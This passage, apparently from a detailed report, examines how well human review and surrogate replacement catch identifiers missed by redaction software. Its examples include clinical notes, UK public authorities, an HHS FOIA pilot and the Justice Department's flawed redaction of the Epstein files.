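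If the hospital has time to review only 1,000 reports and picks them at random, those reports will contain about 370 of the misses, and the same reviewer will find about 185. Reading at random removes identifiers slowly, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many remain.

*Selection by uncertainty* gives reviewers the reports that were hardest for the detector to classify. With a trained tagger, these are reports containing words that scored just below the flagging threshold. With several detectors, they are reports on which the detectors disagree. If the 1,000 most doubtful reports contained 40% of the misses, the reviewer would find 740 misses, four times as many as in a random 1,000 reports.

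The other 60% would stay in reports that nobody opened, and many of them could be *confident misses*. Suppose a tagger with a threshold of 0.5 gives "Tess" a score of 0.3 and "NRH" a score of 0.01, because most capitalised abbreviations in its training notes were medical tests. It misses both, but only "Tess" has a score uncertain enough to prompt human review. "NRH" scores the same as an ordinary word and would probably score about the same in every other note, so selection by uncertainty could leave every copy unreviewed.

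None of the clinical studies described so far measured the share of misses in which the model was confident. The errors Palacios and colleagues examined suggest it could be large. They attribute the missed local identifiers to the instructions, which did not tell the model to redact hospital abbreviations. Nothing in those instructions would lead a model to mark such abbreviations as doubtful. Checking where models disagree would not catch every miss either, because the four best language models in the study shared 20.3% of their misses, mostly ambiguous partial dates and local identifiers.

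*Selection by harm* has people review the documents where a leak would do the most damage, such as psychiatric notes or records of people the recipients may know. It doesn't depend on the detector's scores, so reviewers may find identifiers in those documents that the detector confidently missed. It also keeps the most common identifiers from dominating the choice of documents. In Palacios and colleagues' notes, 72% of the identifiers were dates, so a hospital that ranked notes by expected number of misses might send its reviewers mainly to notes full of dates.

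Considering harm can also change how good a safeguard looks. The final scan in Rorris and colleagues' test flagged only two of 271 surviving identifiers. But those were the only telephone numbers among them, and just three of the 271 were complete details linked to a patient.

A hospital can combine these methods by reading all the high-harm documents, spending most of the remaining time on doubtful ones, and keeping some for a random sample of the documents that neither rule selected. If that sample contains many leaks, the rules are failing to select documents that need review.

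### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose an auditor reads *n* documents, chosen at random from the finished collection, and finds no identifiers. If a share *p* of all documents contains a leak, the chance of drawing *n* clean ones is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is approximately

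**p = 3/n**

For 300 clean documents, the bound is 1%, so up to 100 documents in a collection of 10,000 could still contain an identifier. The true number may be much lower, or even zero.

This bound assumes that the auditor notices every leak. If the auditor notices only a share *s* of the leaking documents, the bound rises to 3/(sn). With s at 80%, 300 apparently clean documents give a bound of 1.25%. The same reasoning applies when the auditor does find leaks.

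| Leaking documents found in a sample of 300 | Upper bound if the auditor notices all | If 80% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.25% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Even 80% may be optimistic. Single readers found over 90% of identifiers in most of the studies described earlier, but the identifiers that remain at this stage have already got past a detector and a reviewer. They are also very rare, which makes people more likely to miss them. An auditor from another hospital would be a better choice, because one who works at the hospital may overlook "NRH" every time it appears in the 300 documents, and the sample will then look clean however many of them contain it.

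At the first Australian annotator's pace without flags, reading 300 reports takes about 11 hours. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean reports and 111 hours. A small sample can therefore rule out a serious failure, but showing that leaks are very rare takes much more reading.

The bound also depends on how the office handles the sample. The office has to draw the documents after the last change to the text and count every leak the auditor finds, including those that staff then fix. It cannot keep drawing samples until one has no leaks. It also cannot treat the complete files of 15 patients as 300 randomly chosen documents, because a detector that misses a name in one note will often miss it in the patient's other notes.

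### Documents, patients and mentions

Even if few documents leak an identifier, many patients can be affected. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 3,617 documents from 165 patients, about 22 each. If 1% of documents contained a leak and leaks were spread at random, about 20% of patients with 22 documents would have at least one (1 − 0.99^22).

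Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, report leaks by mention, document and person. They combined 13 detectors, kept every flag, and tested the combination on 400 German cardiology letters into which they had inserted invented identifiers. Only one of 2,800 mentions of a person remained, but 9.5% of letters and 13.3% of patients still had at least one identifier of some type left.

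The same combination found 99.58% of the words naming people in a set of court judgments, but 47 of the 1,268 judgments (3.7%) still contained a name. It also removed about 15% of the ordinary words. Reporting only the 99.58% hides both problems, so an organisation should also report how many documents and people are affected.

### Comparing two independent searches

Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. In redaction, the first catch is the set of identifiers the detector flags, and the second is the set found by a reader who has not seen those flags.

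Suppose the detector finds 960 identifiers and the reader finds 900, with 880 in common. The detector has found 880 of the reader's 900, or 97.8%. If it found the same share of all identifiers, the total is

**960 × 900 / 880 ≈ 982**

Together they found 960 + 900 − 880 = 980, so about two remain.

The estimate assumes that the detector and the reader miss identifiers independently. If the documents also contain 40 local abbreviations that neither one recognises, none of the three counts changes, so the estimate is still two, while the true number is over 40.

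In the 2004 nursing notes described earlier, comparing two doctors' marks in this way would have put the share of known identifiers remaining at about 2.5%, but the true figure was 6%.

The Singapore experiment on indirect identifiers gives a worse result. The model found 94 groups and the unaided reviewers found 45, with at least 41 in common. That gives an estimated total of at most 103, which would leave about five groups unfound. At least 28 of the 126 planted groups actually remained, so an office that relied on the estimate would have wrongly thought its work was nearly finished. Direct identifiers should be easier for people to find.

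Three precautions reduce the error. The reader must work without seeing the detector's flags, because someone who starts from them will agree with the detector too often. Someone must also remove false marks from both lists before counting the overlap. Separate estimates for names, record numbers and hospitals help because identifiers within each group are more similar in how hard they are to find. These precautions still don't reveal identifiers that both the detector and the reader would always miss, so it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

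Replacing the human reader with a second language model saves time but probably makes the problem worse, because Palacios and colleagues' models missed many of the same identifiers. Comparing lists is still a good way to find errors. Those models flagged identifiers that were missing from the human answer key.

### Planting identifiers

An organisation can measure the catch rate, *c*, directly by planting invented identifiers in the text that reviewers read and counting how many they mark. It should plant them after the detector has run, so that they appear unflagged, like real misses.

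Suppose a hospital plants 100 identifiers and its reviewers mark 60 of them. Their catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 69%. If they also found 90 real identifiers that the detector had missed, those 90 are about 60% of the detector's misses. The detector therefore missed about 150, and about 60 remain. The uncertainty in the catch rate alone means that anywhere from 40 to 90 could remain.

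The same method can measure how many leaks an auditor notices, which supplies the value of s for the sampling formula.

The planted identifiers have to be as hard to spot as the real misses. Planting a full name in the first line mostly tests whether reviewers can spot full names. The hospital could start with identifiers that its detector has missed, such as "NRH", and invent new ones of the same form for similar sentences. Even so, it can only plant types of identifier that someone has thought of.

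No one appears to have published a test of planted identifiers in redaction. The best evidence comes from airports, which have long used *threat image projection*. This software adds stored x-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted threat images and 728 screeners. The software aimed to add a planted image to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Scores on planted items therefore give some indication of how well people find real ones.

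Reaching a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, took about 100 planted images per screener. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. That would take about 170 images by the standard formula, which fitted their data, and 0.9 would take about 390. The 100 images were enough for 0.7 only when screeners found fewer than 90% of the fakes on average, because good and bad screeners score similarly on easy fakes.

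Planted items can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with inserted threats. The screeners judged 34% to be badly placed or to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. Screeners could learn to look for such mistakes instead of threats. Similarly, if a planted phrase begins with "his sister" in a note about Ellen Parkinson, the reviewer may notice the wrong pronoun before the name that follows.

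### Whether planted items improve the search

Planting also makes targets more common, which could lead people to find more of the real ones. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many threats. The screeners were better at detecting threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

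The benefit may come from a greater willingness to say that something is there. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, used laboratory images, 4% of which contained a target. In one condition, two people checked each image independently. In the other, one person checked each image, and people used the time saved to check extra images that all contained a target, which raised the overall share with a target to 44%. In two small experiments, people in the second condition found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other things improved little, if at all.

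Chen and Howe advise against trying this in breast screening, where each false alarm can mean recalling a patient for tests. In redaction, a false alarm usually removes one harmless word, so the same change in behaviour could be worthwhile, especially before a public release. They also compared planting with using a second reader, so their comparison doesn't show that planting is useless when the alternative is one reader without planted items.

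The planted items have to resemble the rare ones. In an earlier experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting patients' names may therefore not help reviewers find hospital abbreviations.

Measuring reviewers' catch rate takes far fewer planted identifiers than changing how they search. At the airport's rate, about one Australian report in 34 would contain a planted identifier. Reports already average 0.37 real unflagged identifiers each, so planting at that rate would hardly make unflagged identifiers more common. Planting one in every report would make them nearly four times as common, but reviewers would spend much more time marking invented ones.

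### Removing planted identifiers safely

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it, because the fake may have distracted them from a real threat. Redaction software could follow a similar procedure:

1. Leave the original text unchanged, add the planted identifiers to a separate review copy, and record where each one is.
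2. Have the reviewer mark the review copy. Reviewers should know that some identifiers are invented, but not which ones.
3. Reveal the planted identifiers, and show the affected passages again without them.
4. Transfer the reviewer's marks on real text to the original, and build the release version from that.
5. Search the release version for every planted identifier, and check that it matches the original everywhere except at the redactions.

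Deleting the planted identifiers from the review copy and releasing what is left would be riskier. If one deletion failed, a patient's record would contain an invented relative or hospital, and a researcher could not tell it was false. The hospital should also keep planted identifiers out of sentences that contain real ones. Otherwise a single mark might cover both, and the software could discard the real part along with the planted part.

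### Hiding missed identifiers among invented ones

All these methods leave some identifiers in the text. If the software replaces Ellen Parkinson's surname with a label but misses her daughter's name, the daughter's name stands out in "[PATIENT] stable overnight. Daughter Tess will collect her." If it replaces the surname with an invented one instead, the note reads "Hendricks stable overnight. Daughter Tess will collect her," and a reader can't tell whether "Tess" is real. Researchers call this *hiding in plain sight*.

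*Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* calls the use of labels insecure because the larger a collection is, the more certain it is to contain names that redaction missed, and anyone who reads the text can pick them out.

The invented details that replace identifiers have to look like real ones. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of Stanford notes, replaces names with credible names of the same form, replaces record numbers with numbers of the same length and structure, and shifts dates by 3 to 90 days. The name replacement described in *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* accounted for gender but not ethnicity, so an invented name could clash with other details in a note.

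Auditors can't tell real names from invented ones either, so they need an internal copy that shows which words the software replaced.

In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) concluded that replacement could raise the effective rate of a detector with 94 to 98% recall to above 99%, if their early results held elsewhere. The effective rate includes both the identifiers the software replaces and those it misses but that go unnoticed among the replacements. At 94% recall, replacement would have to hide more than five out of every six missed identifiers.

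### Attacks on replaced text

Carrell and colleagues later tested the method on 200 documents from two health care organisations. Four readers, two from the organisation that supplied the text and two outsiders, tried to pick out the real identifiers the tagger had missed. They found 26.8% of these identifiers on average, and only 37.2% of their guesses were right. Readers from the originating organisation found 32% and outsiders 22%.

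Some types of identifier were much better hidden than others. The readers found 9% of the missed ages, 23% of patients' names, 25% of doctors' names and 32% of dates, but 45% of the names of organisations. Replacement therefore gives the least protection to organisation names, which include the hospital names that detectors often miss at a new site.

The same team also tried a *parrot attack*, in which the attacker imitates the detector, on 800 outpatient notes from Washington State in which software had replaced the identifiers it found. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, trained a tagger on those marks, and ran it on the other half. Any identifier the tagger did not flag was treated as a likely leak. The attack works because a detector tends to miss the same kinds of identifier repeatedly, and a tagger trained on its output can miss them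 too.

The attacker correctly picked out 211 of the 310 real identifiers that had leaked (68%) and wrongly suspected 191 invented ones. Just over half of the suspicions were right, but the attacker could not tell from the text which ones. In effect, the attacker reconstructed the detector's flags and then searched the unflagged text, as a reviewer would.

Applying these rates to detectors with 94% and 98% recall shows how much protection replacement might add.

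| Detector's recall | Effective rate against human readers | Effective rate against the parrot attack |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 98.4% | 95.9% |
| 98% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

The 2013 prediction holds against human readers at 98% recall but fails against the parrot attack at both levels. Replacement still adds some protection in every case, but a hospital should not rely on it to make up for a weak detector.

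Stanford's data team replied to the parrot attack in *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020). They argued that an attacker would have to break into their secure data centre, tag all the real and invented identifiers, obtain the data used to train their detector, and build a model to match it. They added that they don't release their training data and that their system is harder to copy because it combines several methods.

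The secure data centre does protect the notes, but only until a hospital publishes them. The argument about training data is weaker, because the attacker in Carrell and colleagues' experiment trained the imitation on the released notes alone. Combining several detection methods may well make imitation harder, but Carrell and colleagues tested only one tagger.

### One invented name or several

Most systems replace a person's name with the same invented name throughout a document. If "Hendricks" appears twelve times and "Parkinson" once, an attacker may guess that "Parkinson" is the real name that the system missed. Osborne and colleagues' software therefore varies the invented names. At each mention, it repeats the previous invented name or picks a new one, with equal probability, so a real name that appears once is one of several different names in the text.

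In simulations where the detector missed 0.1% of identifiers, using several invented names per person instead of one cut the share of leaking documents from 27.1% to 0.1%. At a higher miss rate, the share fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%. Osborne and colleagues calculated these figures with a counting rule rather than by testing an attack. With one invented name per person, they counted any missed critical identifier as a leak. With several, they counted a leak only if the missed identifiers outnumbered the repetitions of the most frequent invented name. But Carrell and colleagues' readers overlooked nearly three quarters of missed identifiers, so the figures for one invented name probably overstate the danger.

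Varying the names also makes the text harder to use. A reader may not realise that "Hendricks", "Lowe" and "Amari" are one patient. Posada and colleagues point out that a fresh random replacement at every mention destroys the links between a patient's notes, which researchers need to follow an illness over time. Osborne and colleagues found that modern language software extracted medical information about equally well either way, but some older methods did worse.

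Keeping the same invented names across documents could let an attacker identify people by matching the most frequent invented names to the most common real ones. Maier and colleagues tried this on four collections with a public list of names and identified nobody. The only names they got right were real ones that the detectors had missed.

A second attack compared the words around each name to link documents about the same person. On a collection of company emails, it ranked the right person first for 72% of queries before the team replaced names and for 0.9% afterwards. Training the attack raised the 0.9% to 3.9%, far above the 0.03% expected by chance. When the team replaced a name only if at least two detectors had flagged it, the number of real names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack succeeded five times as often.

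Invented names also gave some protection against a language model that had to choose the right person from ten candidates. On court judgments, the model chose correctly 11% of the time with invented names, close to the 10% expected by chance, and 34% of the time with labels. Maier and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the public judgments in training and that false names interfered with its recall. An attacker who knows which names are invented can remove this protection by replacing them with labels.

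None of these attackers knew a patient personally. A neighbour who knows a patient could search the released notes for "Parkinson" without having to work out which names are invented.

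## Legal duties and practice in public bodies

A public body must protect the people named in the records it releases, but it must also release whatever the law doesn't exempt. If it hides too much, it may be breaking the law, whereas a hospital would lose some research data. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), for example, an agency that withholds part of a record must still release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

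Data protection law mostly applies to the result of redaction. It rarely requires a person to check the software's work, and it never sets the number of identifiers that person must find. Public bodies rely on human review anyway, but they publish very little evidence of how well it works.

### When redacted text counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it stop applying once information no longer identifies anyone. HIPAA is similar, but the GDPR has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's list of 18 items. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them, directly or indirectly, by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Removing every name from Ellen Parkinson's note would not be enough if readers could still work out who the retired harbour pilot was.

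The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, included a test for identification risk in its 2025 guidance on anonymisation. An organisation imagines a *motivated intruder*, a reasonably competent person who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the text. The intruder can search the internet, use public records and ask people questions, but has no specialist hacking skills and doesn't break the law. The risk of identification has to be sufficiently remote, but it doesn't have to be zero. The test doesn't cover a neighbour who already knows the person described, so the organisation has to consider such readers separately.

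Lermen and colleagues' experiment showed that language models have made the motivated intruder more capable. Under recital 26, available technology is a factor in deciding whether a person is identifiable, so a public body that tests its documents without a language model may underestimate the risk of re-identification.

Whether data is personal can also depend on who receives it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal data for the organisation that can decode it, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling could help a hospital that shares notes with a few researchers under contract, but it is much less help to an agency that publishes records online, because readers may include people who know the patient.

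### Whether a person has to check

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under EU guidelines from 2018, an organisation can't avoid the article by having a person routinely accept the machine's output. Human oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 but similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it.

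A reviewer who approves flags without reading the rest of the page would struggle to meet that standard. But Article 22 may not apply to most redaction, because hiding a name doesn't usually decide anything about the person. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, accepts that redaction may not always be a "decision", but argues that the consequences of a wrongful disclosure are serious enough for the requirement to apply. That reading seems too broad, because an accidental disclosure, though serious, is a failure to protect data rather than an automated decision about someone.

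The GDPR's security rules give a firmer basis for checking. Article 32 requires safeguards that match the risk, including, where appropriate, regular tests of whether they work. Article 5 also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. A measured catch rate, or an independent search of a random sample, would be much better evidence of compliance than a log of approvals.

### The EU AI Act

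The EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule on human oversight, but it probably doesn't cover software that only redacts. Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, which developers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

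The Act's Annex III lists most high-risk uses, including helping judges to research and interpret facts and law. Recital 61 explains that this category doesn't cover purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judicial decisions. Annex III doesn't mention redaction by other public bodies. A redaction product could still be high-risk if it also does something on the list, such as assessing people's claims for benefits.

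Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest. The postponement would make little difference to an office whose software only redacts.

Such an office could still follow Article 14 voluntarily, but making reviewers "aware" of automation bias is a weak safeguard if it means only a slide in a training course. In the mammogram experiments described earlier, people relied less on the software's marks when told it was more fallible. An office could apply this finding by regularly showing reviewers real identifiers that its detector has missed.

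### What UK authorities say they do

In October 2024, Chen sent freedom-of-information requests to 44 UK public authorities, asking about their redaction standards, software, human review, training and difficulties. Authorities are legally obliged to answer such requests, which is an advantage over an ordinary survey, but 14 either didn't reply or refused on grounds of cost.

| Type of authority | Asked | Answered | Held no redaction policy or procedure |
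|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Service trusts | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Government bodies | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Universities | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| Total | 44 | 30 | 15 |

Half of the authorities that answered had no formal policy, but 13 of those 15 were universities. Only two of the other 13 authorities that answered had none. The figure is also weak evidence about central government, where six of the ten bodies gave no usable answer. An earlier study by Chen and a colleague, which Chen cites, found that 66.4% of the authorities surveyed lacked official redaction procedures, so the problem isn't confined to this sample.

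"Not held" means that the authority has no recorded information. Staff may still follow a consistent unwritten practice, but nobody outside the office could check it. Some authorities that gave fuller answers also lacked a redaction standard. The London School of Economics told Chen that it used none and that staff redact whatever a legal exemption covers. The exemptions determine which information can be withheld but not, for example, whether a second person should read the text.

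Only one authority reported using AI for redaction, and it was still introducing the software, Smartbox.ai. It said the software would first identify personal information and a team member would then review "the documents and the proposed redactions". If the reviewer reads the documents as well as the proposals, the process covers both checking the proposed redactions and looking for personal information the software missed. The authority's answer did not include error rates.

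Six of the 30 authorities reported some training in redaction, seven said they offered none, and 17 held no information about it. Only four described their difficulties in detail. Bradford District Care, an NHS trust, mentioned software crashes, missed information and inconsistent results between staff. Queen Mary University of London said its reviewers found it hard to stay consistent over a very large number of pages.

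These answers are two years old, so more authorities may have adopted AI since. Their workload gives them a reason to. According to Chen, UK authorities received 70,475 information requests in 2023, 34% more than the year before, and they normally have 20 working days to answer each one.

Chen recommends training staff in manual redaction first and letting them use AI only after they pass an assessment. The software would then assign confidence scores, and people would examine passages with medium or low confidence, while clear documents would go through with little intervention. Starting with manual training is sensible, partly because it lets the office measure what share of identifiers staff find without the software. Routing by confidence score is riskier, because the software could miss an identifier such as "NRH" with high confidence and pass the document as clear. Chen adds two independent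 reviewers for quality assurance, but they would help only if they also read some of the documents the software marks as clear.

### Court decisions in France

France publishes court decisions online, and its highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, runs the database for the ordinary courts. By law, the courts must remove the names of parties and other private individuals mentioned in a decision before releasing it to the public. They must also remove other identifying details if disclosure would threaten the safety or privacy of these people or those close to them. The same protection can extend to judges and court clerks.

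The Cour de cassation uses a trained tagger to find identifiers, and staff check and correct its flags in Label, an open-source program the court built. Someone affected by a published decision can ask the court to remove more details or restore some.

A judge who has handled the case can decide whether details other than names should be removed. It makes sense to leave these indirect identifiers to the judge, who knows the facts and has some idea of who might recognise the people involved. A reviewer working through hundreds of unfamiliar decisions usually has neither advantage.

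Anonymisation errors can still cause harm even though the AI Act treats the task as "ancillary". The GDPR continues to apply to any name that a court publishes by mistake.

### The US health department's pilot

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing AI at every stage of answering FOIA requests. The software searches for records, identifies duplicates, helps decide which documents are relevant and proposes redactions with reasons. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and says that human analysts review and approve all its suggestions.

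In one case, the software processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. HHS reports that reviewers found no unredacted name, personal address or identifying number in the pages they read. It doesn't say how many pages they read or how they chose them. Under the earlier rule for clean random samples, about 130 of the 13,089 pages could still contain an identifier if reviewers read 300, and more than 1,200 if they read only 30.

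HHS also says that records submitted for its review have had an error rate below 5%, but it doesn't define an error. The table shows how widely the possible meanings differ for a batch of 13,089 pages with an error rate of exactly 5%.

| What counts as the error rate | What 5% would mean for this batch |
|---|---|
| Share of redactions that were unnecessary | About 7,400 passages wrongly hidden |
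| Share of pages with any error | About 650 pages |
| Share of identifiers missed | About 7,800 identifiers exposed, if every redaction was a correct identifier |

Under the third meaning, there would be 7,800 missed identifiers, an average of more than one for every two pages. That is hard to reconcile with the clean pages, unless people read very few of them. The rate also seems to describe the software's output before the analysts corrected it, so it doesn't show how many errors the analysts caught or introduced.

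Reviewing every suggestion is also a lot of work. At two seconds each, approving 148,813 redactions would take about 83 hours, ten times as long as the software took to make them. HHS doesn't report how much time its analysts spent or whether they read the unmarked text for missed identifiers. If they judged only the proposed redactions, they could not have caught anything the software missed.

Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, reported on 28 September on a wider federal plan to use AI for FOIA requests, and warned that agencies might withhold even more information. The HHS pilot doesn't show whether this would happen, because its overview gives no separate figure for unnecessary redactions. Requesters would have trouble checking, since they can't see the redacted text.

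### How the Justice Department reviewed the Epstein files

When the US Justice Department released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019, it exposed victims' names and also hid information it should have released. The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which became law in November 2025, gave the department 30 days to publish nearly everything it held. The law allowed redactions to protect victims' privacy, among other reasons, but prohibited them on grounds of embarrassment, reputational harm or political sensitivity.

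According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated 4 January, the review software highlighted names on a confidential list of victims. The protocol warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and mark people who weren't victims, and that it did not work on images or Excel files. It told reviewers to read each document in full and check carefully for other names.

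The protocol also required reviewers to consider whether indirect identifiers, such as a victim's school, job or relatives, could reveal who she was. Some witnesses at an earlier trial had testified under first names so common that the department left those names off the list. When a reviewer found one of them, they had to decide from the context whether it referred to the witness.

The Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 30 January, describes several rounds of checking.

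| Check | Who did it | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| First review | More than 500 staff | The collected files |
| Second review | 40 attorneys | Samples of the first reviewers' work |
| New York check, for material under court orders | Federal prosecutors in Manhattan | Documents in which a search found a known victim's name, especially sensitive documents, and a random sample of the rest |
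| Florida check, for that office's files | 36 attorneys, then 10 | The files, then the redactions, followed by searches for sensitive information about victims |

The letter includes no sample sizes or error rates. A search for known victims' names can catch a name that a reviewer skipped, but if it uses the same list as the highlighting, both will miss any victim who isn't on the list. The random sample in New York could reveal such omissions, and would have been even more useful if the department had published the results.

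Reviewers also worked under severe time pressure. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026) reports that the Criminal Division required each reviewer to review 1,000 pages a day, and that more than two thirds of its 232 reviewers fell short, according to a person familiar with the process. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 29 seconds per page. Reading a 300-word page in that time means reading about 600 words a minute, twice the pace of the doctors in the 2004 nursing-note experiment. Many pages may have been short, irrelevant or duplicates, which take less time, but the quota still left little time for the careful reading the protocol required.

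### Exposed names

By the end of January 2026, the department had released nearly 3.5 million pages, and victims and their lawyers soon found names that it should have removed. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia, All Oversight Democrats, Demand Answers* (2026) describes one document that showed a child victim's name 20 times and an email that listed 32 child victims with only one name redacted. These examples come from the administration's political opponents, but a letter they wrote also cites a *Wall Street Journal* review that found at least 43 victims' names.

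The Justice Department took down several thousand documents and media files that might have identified victims, according to AP's *Justice Dept. makes major changes to latest release of Epstein files* (2026). It blamed "technical or human error" without saying which. Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said the errors affected ".001 percent of all the materials".

Blanche's percentage is difficult to interpret. If it referred to pages, it would mean about 35 of the 3.5 million, far fewer than the documents the department withdrew. Some of the withdrawn documents may have contained no errors, because the department was removing anything that might identify a victim. In any case, a share of all pages is a poor measure of harm, because the email with 31 unredacted names could count as a single page.

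The mistakes also affected people who had nothing to do with the release. AP reports that three brothers on trial in New York for sex trafficking asked for a mistrial after their names appeared in the files. The judge tentatively refused, and a prosecutor confirmed that at least one of the documents should have had redactions.

The department said it would withdraw a document promptly when a victim raised a concern, and aimed to post a corrected version within 24 to 36 hours. This process limits further exposure, but it relies on victims searching for their own names, and people may already have copied the document.

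### Unnecessary redactions

Members of Congress began reading the unredacted files in February. In ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026), the Democratic representative Jamie Raskin describes "tons of completely unnecessary redactions" as well as victims whose identities were exposed. After the Republican Thomas Massie raised specific examples, the Justice Department restored names that did not belong to victims. Blanche said the department was hiding nothing.

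Ro Khanna, another Democrat, had the impression that the department had hidden every woman's name. The protocol required reviewers to cover the faces of nearly all women in images, because they couldn't tell from a picture who was a victim, but for names it required them to check the victim list and the context. Khanna's impression therefore doesn't establish that the department had a blanket rule for names or that reviewers applied one.

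The clearest mistake was the redaction of one of Epstein's own email addresses, which the protocol explicitly said not to redact. Several layers of review did not correct the error before release. The department acknowledged it in July, according to Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026). It continued to defend nearly all its other redactions.

Some inconsistencies arose because the list of victims changed during the review. The Department of Justice told Congress that it added victims' names to the guidance as their lawyers supplied them. It also concluded that some people on the list were not victims and stopped redacting their names, so earlier documents could hide names that later ones showed. The department could have reduced this problem by searching all the finished documents again each time the list changed. In its letter, it mentions extra steps to limit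 the inconsistencies but says that some probably remain.

The department also chose to withhold foreign-language documents because first-level reviewers couldn't tell whether the law covered them. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) reports that Katie Phang, a journalist and lawyer, sued in April over missing records and improper redactions. In June, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to start reviewing the foreign-language material, and in October an appeals court refused to pause that order. The department maintains that the law doesn't require the review and that Phang has no right to sue.

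Sullivan also ordered the department to unredact several files or explain why it couldn't, according to CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*. The department first responded that its redactions were appropriate, according to ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026). It later gave the judge ten unredacted documents to examine in private, and Scripps News' *Judge reviewing whether DOJ over-redacted Epstein documents* (2026) reported at the end of July that the examination was under way.

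Members of both parties have criticized the release. In November, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee accused the administration of botching it, according to AP's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

### The role of AI in the Epstein review

A sworn declaration that became public in November identified the Justice Department's review software as Everlaw, a legal document platform with AI features. Raw Story's *DOJ's 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) reports that the filings described a second round of review and included instructions for applying redactions in batches and for changing or removing them. It was unclear whether reviewers had used Everlaw's generative AI tools on the material Phang discussed.

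Phang (2026) went further, writing that Blanche had admitted using AI software "to redact & withhold documents". That is one party's reading of the declaration. Using a platform that includes AI doesn't show that AI chose the redactions. The name highlighting in the January protocol, for instance, could have come from an ordinary search for names on a list.

None of these sources shows whether software or a reviewer caused any particular exposed name or unnecessary redaction. A batch action or a reviewer's mistake on a single page might explain the hidden email address. The email listing 32 children could have been an image on which highlighting didn't work, or a reviewer could have skipped over highlighted names.

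According to Raw Story, Sullivan ordered the department to produce its administrative record by 1 December. The record could show what instructions reviewers received. To explain individual errors, investigators would also need a log for each document showing which names the software highlighted, who opened the file, and which redactions each person added or removed.
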